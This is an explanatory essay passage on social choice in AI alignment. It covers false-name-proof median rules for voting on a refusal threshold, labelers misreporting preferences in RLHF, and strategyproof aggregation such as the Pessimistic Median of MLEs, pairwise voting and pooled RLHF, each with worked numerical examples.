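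A random sample of residents, given information and time to discuss, is a reasonable compromise, and deliberation has sometimes brought people's rankings closer to a common axis. But a sample still depends on who can take part. OpenAI recruited only people who could read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States. Their rankings are evidence about those participants, and treating them as a mandate from everyone the models affect requires further argument.

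### Duplicate accounts

If the library holds its vote online, one person may be able to open several accounts. The temptation to do this is greater when the vote sets a refusal threshold than when it sets response length, because someone who wants answers to dangerous questions can gain a lot from a permissive threshold.

In *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011) call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting or by voting more than once. The median rule is not false-name-proof. In their example, three voters have peaks at 1, 2 and 3, so the median is 2. If the first voter adds two false accounts, the reports become 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the median moves to that voter's peak of 1.

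On a line, the only anonymous and efficient rules with this property are the medians with all n − 1 phantoms at one fixed point, such as a threshold of 2. That point must stay the same however many people vote.

1. If the other voters' reports lie on both sides of 2, or include 2 itself, the outcome is 2. No number of extra accounts can change that.
2. If the others all report more than 2, a voter can bring about only thresholds from 2 up to the lowest of their reports, with one account or with fifty. An honest report from one account already gets her the best of these.
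3. If the others all report less than 2, the same argument applies in the other direction.

Any rule whose phantoms change with the number of votes in some other way gives some voter a chance to manipulate the threshold. Suppose a rule has one phantom at 2 when there are two votes, and phantoms at 2 and 5 when there are three. Two voters with peaks of 3 and 4 get a threshold of 3. If the voter with the peak of 4 opens another account and votes 4 again, the votes and phantoms are 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, and she gets a threshold of 4.

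The board has already seen these rules, which make honesty obviously the best strategy but let one member keep the outcome at the fixed point. If 99 patrons want a threshold of 4 and one wants 2, the outcome is 2, and the total distance from the voters' peaks is 198, compared with 2 under the plain median. Todo and colleagues prove that for every deterministic false-name-proof rule, the worst-case ratio of the rule's total distance to the median's grows in proportion to the number of voters, and that lotteries don't remove this growth.

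A safety floor is compatible with these rules, because they remain false-name-proof when the designer sets fixed lower and upper limits on the outcome. The limits also restrict how much a single account can change the outcome. With the fixed point at 0, one prankster could make the assistant refuse everything, but with a lower limit of 1 it would still answer questions about opening hours.

The argument uses only the order of the thresholds, so it also works when there are only a few risk classes. Todo and colleagues show that, for points on a tree, the corresponding rules choose the efficient point nearest to a point fixed in advance. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (2019) examines which other networks of separate points have an efficient false-name-proof rule.

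A simpler remedy is for the library to accept one vote per library card and keep the median. The check doesn't have to be perfect. If 1,001 patrons vote honestly and 50 false accounts all report 5, the median moves up 25 places in the sorted list of real reports. With only six possible thresholds, the reports across those 25 places may well be the same number, in which case the median stays the same.

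## Medians over preferences learned from comparisons

A board can vote on response length or a refusal threshold because each is a single number, but most of an AI model's behaviour has no such number. Developers shape that behaviour largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people called labelers compare two responses to the same prompt and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Labelers never name a peak, so a developer who wants to use a median must first work out from the comparisons what to take the median of.

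### Reward vectors

Theoretical work on RLHF usually represents a response as a list of numbers, called features, and assumes that a labeler's reward for the response is a weighted sum of them. These weights form the labeler's reward vector. For example, if the features are detail and friendliness, response *a* might score 1/2 on both, while response *b* scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on friendliness. Ruth cares only about detail, so her reward vector is (1, 0), and *a* is worth 1/2 to her and *b* is worth 3/4. Omar cares only about friendliness, so his reward vector is (0, 1), and *a* is worth 1/2 to him and *b* is worth 0.

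The standard Bradley–Terry–Luce model assumes that people waver between responses of similar value. A labeler whose rewards are r(a) and r(b) chooses *a* with probability

exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

Ruth therefore chooses *b* only 56 percent of the time. With enough comparisons between varied responses, a developer can find the vector that makes her choices most likely, called her maximum likelihood estimate (MLE).

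### A lie about friendliness

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues asked whether labelers can gain by answering as if they had a different reward vector. One of their examples uses the two responses above and a method that estimates each labeler's vector, then maximizes the total reward. They assume enough data for accurate estimates.

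| | Response *a* | Response *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Omar, (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ruth, honest, (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| **Total if Ruth is honest** | 1 | 3/4 |
| Ruth, lying, (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| **Total if Ruth lies** | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If Ruth pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes detail, the method picks *b* instead of *a*, and her true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4. On this pair, lying only means choosing *b* 68 percent of the time instead of 56.

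A method that protects the worst-off labeler has the same weakness. Suppose Omar's vector is (1/2, 1/2). Response *a* gives both labelers 1/2, and *b* gives Omar 3/8, so the method picks *a*. If Ruth tells the same lie, *a* appears worth nothing to her, and the method picks *b*.

One liar can do much more damage if there is a feature that nobody cares about, such as the number of bullet points. Suppose Ruth cares only about friendliness, with a weight of 1, and the other labelers care only about detail, with weights that add up to 1. Response *a* scores 0.99 on detail and 0 on the rest. Response *b* scores 0.1 on friendliness, 0.995 on bullet points and 0 on detail. The honest totals are 0.99 for *a* and 0.1 for *b*. If Ruth claims to care only about bullet points, *b* appears to win by 0.995 to 0.99, and the true total falls to 0.1. If *b*'s friendliness score were close to 0, almost all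 of the true total would be lost.

This example depends on the other labelers' preferences being weak enough that together they weigh no more than the strongest preference Ruth can claim. If ten others each gave detail a weight of 1, *a* would have a total of 9.9, and Ruth's lie would fail.

### What strategyproofness costs in the worst case

By treating labelers as voters, Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total reward.

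1. Give every response its own feature. A reward vector can then assign any value to any response, so it can express any ranking. Let each labeler's favourite be worth 1 to her, her second choice almost 1, and everything else almost nothing.
2. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method that never uses chance either has a dictator or can produce at most two responses.
3. Suppose Ruth is the dictator. She ranks *x* first and *y* second, and everyone else ranks *y* first and *x* last. The method picks *x*, with a total of about 1, although *y* has a total of almost k.
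4. If only two responses can ever win, all the labelers may value both at almost nothing.

Lotteries don't help. Allan Gibbard showed in the 1970s that every strategyproof lottery over unrestricted rankings is a mixture of dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed alternatives. If each of k labelers has a different favourite but all share a second choice that they value almost as much, a random dictator's favourite has a total utility of about 1, while the shared second choice has almost k.

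Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the bound as a worst case. It arises when a compromise that nearly everyone likes is nobody's favourite, or is the favourite of everyone except the dictator. A strategyproof method can do much better when labelers mostly agree.

Several research groups have also designed payment schemes that reward labelers for honesty. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. They also describe a 2024 proposal by Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan to make honesty worthwhile by adjusting the weight of each labeler's feedback over time. That proposal assumes that labelers want to influence the estimated rewards, but a labeler with an agenda presumably cares about what the model does.

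### Voting on directions

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound without using payments by restricting what the model can do. A policy is a way of responding to all prompts, and it has an average score on each feature. They assume that the achievable averages fill a box. For example, if detail and friendliness can each average anything from −1 to 1, then for each combination of the two there must be a policy that achieves it.

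When the achievable feature vectors form a box, a labeler with a linear reward wants each feature at one end of its range. If her weight on friendliness is positive, she wants the friendliest possible assistant, and if it is negative, the least friendly. The size of the weight doesn't affect which end she prefers. A developer can therefore take the coordinatewise median of the labelers' reward vectors and choose the best policy for it. With an odd number of labelers and no zero weights, the median weight on each feature has the same sign as most labelers' weights, so a majority vote decides which end of the range is chosen.

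Ruth then can't gain by misreporting her weights, as in a vote on several yes/no questions, because her reward is a sum over features and exaggerating a weight doesn't change its sign.

The developer has to estimate the vectors, so the full algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, allows for error:

1. Estimate each labeler's reward vector from her comparisons.
2. Build a confidence set around each estimate, a region that very probably contains the vector the labeler answered with. The region shrinks as she makes more comparisons.
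3. Pick one vector from each region and take the coordinatewise median. All possible picks together give a set of candidate medians.
4. Score each policy by its average reward under whichever candidate median is worst for it.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Step 4 is the pessimistic part. It stops the developer from choosing a policy that looks good only because of a badly estimated weight.

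### What fails without a box

The earlier response-length example shows why the box matters. A *w*-word answer was worth 100 ln *w* − 0.5*w* to Ruth, which is linear in the features ln *w* and *w*, with weight vector (100, −0.5). Her favourite length is the ratio of the weights' sizes, 100/0.5 = 200 words. Suppose Omar's vector is now (80, −1), with a peak of 80 words, and Ingrid's is (40, −0.25), with a peak of 160.

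- If everyone is honest, the coordinatewise median is (80, −0.5), and the best length for it is 160 words.
- If Ruth answers as if each word cost her 0.4 instead of 0.5, the median is (80, −0.4), and the best length is 200 words, her favourite.

If the three had reported their peaks instead, the median would also have been 160, and Ruth could not have raised it. The median of the vectors can be manipulated because a longer answer has more of both features. No answer combines a high ln *w* with a low *w*, so the achievable averages don't fill a box. The assistant has to trade one feature against the other, and how it does so depends on the sizes of the median weights.

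The two assumptions are therefore hard to satisfy together. A reward that is linear in length has no peak between the ends of the scale, so on a box the assistant's answers would be as long or as short as possible. Adding a feature such as ln *w* allows a peak, but the features then no longer form a box. Many features of real responses are also linked. For example, a thorough answer can't be very short. Averaging over many prompts makes more combinations possible, but probably not all of them.

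### Guarantees with estimated vectors

On a box, no labeler could gain by lying if the developer knew every reported vector exactly. Since the developer only has estimates, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove an approximate guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, a labeler gains no more from lying than a constant times

κ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

- n is the number of comparisons per labeler. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound.
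- d is the number of features.
- k is the number of labelers. It matters little because it appears only inside a logarithm.
- κ, the coverage coefficient, is smaller the better the pairs shown to the labeler cover everything that a policy might do. If Ruth rarely sees two responses that differ in friendliness, her comparisons reveal little about her weight on it, and κ is large. She can't change κ, because it depends on the pairs and not on her answers.

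The comparison data must cover every policy because a lie might lead to any of them. If the developer only wants honesty to be best for each labeler when the others are also honest, it is enough for the data to cover the policy that results from honest answers.

Labelers still have one reason to lie. If Ruth likes friendliness only slightly, an estimation error could make her small positive weight negative, and she can exaggerate to guard against this. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that such lies don't weaken their guarantee for the group, because they only make the algorithm more likely to get the sign of the weight right.

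That guarantee limits how far the average reward falls below the best possible. The shortfall is at most of the order of

√(d log(k/δ) / k) + C k √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where C measures how well the data cover the best policy. The second term comes from estimation error, and it grows with the number of labelers. If the developer doubles the number of labelers, each must make about four times as many comparisons to keep this term constant, which means eight times as many in total.

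The first term is the loss from using a median when the goal is the highest average reward. In the March 2025 version of the proof, it shrinks as the group grows, because the proof assumes that the median of independently drawn weights approaches their average. This holds when the weights are distributed symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 60 percent of people give friendliness a weight of 0.1 and 40 percent a weight of −1. Even with many labelers, the median weight stays near 0.1 and the average near −0.34. The algorithm then makes the assistant as friendly as possible, although making it as unfriendly as possible would give the highest average reward. The guarantee therefore needs a further condition, such as symmetry, which that version does not state.

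### Voting on pairs instead of features

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) does not make the box assumption. It takes the reward vectors as given and studies only how to combine them. In its model, the assistant repeatedly chooses between two responses, and a labeler's benefit is her gain compared with making each choice by coin toss.

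Let α be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let p be the probability that the model chooses the first. A labeler with reward vector θ gains (p − 1/2)(θ · α). Her average gain over all pairs is θ · ψ, where ψ is the average of (p − 1/2)α. Wojtowicz and colleagues call ψ the model's impact, and the set of all achievable impacts the impact space. The model affects each labeler's welfare only through ψ.

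Suppose the assistant meets three kinds of response pair equally often, in which the first response has one unit more detail, one unit more friendliness, or one unit more of both. The assistant's impact on detail reaches its maximum of 1/3 only if it always chooses the first response in the first and third kinds. Its impact on friendliness is then at least 0, although it could be as low as −1/3 with other choices. The impact space is therefore not a box, so the labelers can't vote on each feature separately.

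Labelers can still vote on each pair. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is strategyproof if extra votes for a response never make the assistant less likely to choose it. A labeler's gain is a sum over pairs, so the argument for voting on separate classes of request also applies. Suppose the reward vectors are (3, −1) for Ruth, (−1, 3) for Omar and (−1, −1) for Ingrid.

| The first response has more | Value to Ruth | Value to Omar | Value to Ingrid | Majority |
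|---|---|---|---|---|
| detail | 3 | −1 | −1 | against |
| friendliness | −1 | 3 | −1 | against |
| of both | 2 | 2 | −2 | in favour |

No reward vector agrees with all three majorities, because if both weights are negative, their sum is too. But a single model can still have the same impact as the vote. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every impact in the interior of the impact space is produced by some reward vector if the model chooses with Bradley–Terry–Luce probabilities. Here the three majority decisions cancel out, so the impact is (0, 0), and the matching model chooses each option in every pair with probability 1/2. Each labeler is as well off with this model as with the vote, although the two give different answers.

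### One model in place of a lottery

Choosing a labeler at random and using her preferences to answer every pair is also strategyproof. With strictly convex preferences, a unanimous strategyproof rule must be a random dictatorship of this kind. Linear rewards are a much narrower domain and also allow other rules, such as majority votes on pairs.

The developer doesn't have to hold the lottery or train a separate model for each labeler:

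1. For each labeler, calculate the impact of a model that always chooses the response she prefers.
2. Average these impacts, using weights fixed before anyone reports.
3. Find the reward vector whose impact equals the average, and deploy that model.

The model's own randomness then replaces the lottery, and every labeler expects the same benefit from the model as from the lottery. If the average lies on the edge of the impact space, as it does when everybody agrees, a single model can get arbitrarily close to it but never reach it. The developer must also know which pairs the assistant will face to do the calculation.

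The result may be far from the best total. In the example, the three labelers' ideal impacts are (1/3, 0), (0, 1/3) and (−1/3, −1/3). Their average is (0, 0), so the lottery again has the same impact as tossing coins. A model that always chose the first response would give Ruth and Omar 2/3 each and Ingrid −2/3, for a total of 2/3 instead of 0. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever the lottery's weights, there are preferences for which it achieves almost none of the best total. Their proof uses people who disagree strongly about one feature and share a mild preference about another. The first feature determines which response each person prefers, so the lottery almost ignores the preference they share.

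To see how much the lottery loses on real preferences, they used Community Alignment, a data set of more than 200,000 comparisons of AI responses by over 3,000 people in five countries. They kept the 2,387 people with at least 20 comparisons, described the responses by 15 features and estimated a reward vector for each person. The lottery with equal weights lost 26.0 percent of the best total. On average, about 80 percent of the people preferred the same response in a pair. In data on three other kinds of decision, the loss ranged from 15.7 percent for choosing kidney recipients to 41.8 percent for dilemmas in which a car must hit one of two groups. The loss was larger where people disagreed more.

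The 2,387 people had no reason to lie, so the test measures the loss from using the lottery, not how much lying it prevents. Some people did worse under the lottery than under coin tosses, but some also did worse under the model that maximized the total. The figures also depend on the estimated vectors, which predicted an average of 74.5 percent of each person's remaining choices. When Wojtowicz and colleagues added a squared term for each feature, which lets a person prefer a moderate amount of it, accuracy rose to 77.3 percent. But the predicted probabilities fit worse overall, and only 1,079 people's choices became easier to predict.

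### Whether labelers can manipulate ordinary RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing RLHF methods are open to manipulation. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF, which fits one reward vector to everybody's comparisons without regard to who made them, becomes strategyproof in a limit. The two results are compatible because they concern different methods and different kinds of misreporting.

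| | Kleine Buening and colleagues | Wojtowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method | estimates a vector for each labeler, then maximizes the total or the lowest reward | fits one vector to all the comparisons |
| What a labeler can misreport | the direction and the strength of every weight | in the limit, only which response in a pair she prefers |
| Conditions | accurate estimates | the same pairs in training and in use, and labelers who never waver |
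| Result | manipulable | strategyproof |

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the pooled model has the same effect as drawing a random labeler for each pair and copying her choice. If each labeler always makes the same choice from a given pair, her choices show only which response she prefers. Pooled RLHF is then a vote on each pair, and it is a random dictatorship if each labeler's share of the comparisons is the same for every pair.

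Ruth's original lie, pretending to dislike friendliness, gains her little or nothing under the pooled model. If she and Omar never waver, she always chooses *b*, he always chooses *a*, and the pooled model picks each option half the time. Her lie changes nothing, because she would choose *b* anyway. If both waver as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model assumes, the pooled model picks *a* 53 percent of the time when both answer honestly and 47 percent when she lies. The lie raises her average reward by about 0.015, compared with 0.25 under the method that adds up the vectors.

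Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when labelers waver between responses, a labeler always gains by exaggerating her preferences, and the more she exaggerates, the more she gains. But the most extreme exaggeration is to choose the response she prefers every time. Few people would call that a lie, and a developer could ask all labelers to do it.

Developers usually train on everyone's comparisons together, much as in the pooled method, and this limits one person's influence. The pooled model's impact is a weighted average of the labelers' impacts, so each of 2,387 labelers with equal shares has a weight of about 0.04 percent, whatever she reports. When the vectors are added up instead, one labeler can sometimes outweigh all the others.

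But practice doesn't meet the conditions for strategyproofness. People are inconsistent, as the PRISM participants were when they rated nearly identical exchanges. People who write their own prompts, as those participants did, also influence which pairs the model learns from.

Developers also often train a model to give the response with the highest learned reward, instead of choosing between responses with the learned probabilities. Anand Siththaranjan and coauthors pointed out in 2023 that standard RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count. If labelers compare every pair of responses equally often, and the features let the reward model score each response separately, the response with the most wins gets the highest reward.

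Suppose three of five labelers rank the responses *x*, *y*, *z*, and the other two rank them *y*, *z*, *x*. Each labeler compares all three pairs and answers consistently. Response *x* wins 6 comparisons, *y* wins 7 and *z* wins 2, so the model gives *y*. If one of the first three claims to prefer *z* to *y*, then *x* and *y* both win 6. If ties go to the alphabetically earlier response, the model gives *x*, her favourite. The lie does her no harm because the model never has to choose between *y* and *z*. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' setting, the assistant would face that pair as often as the labelers did, and her lie would make it choose *z* over *y* more often.
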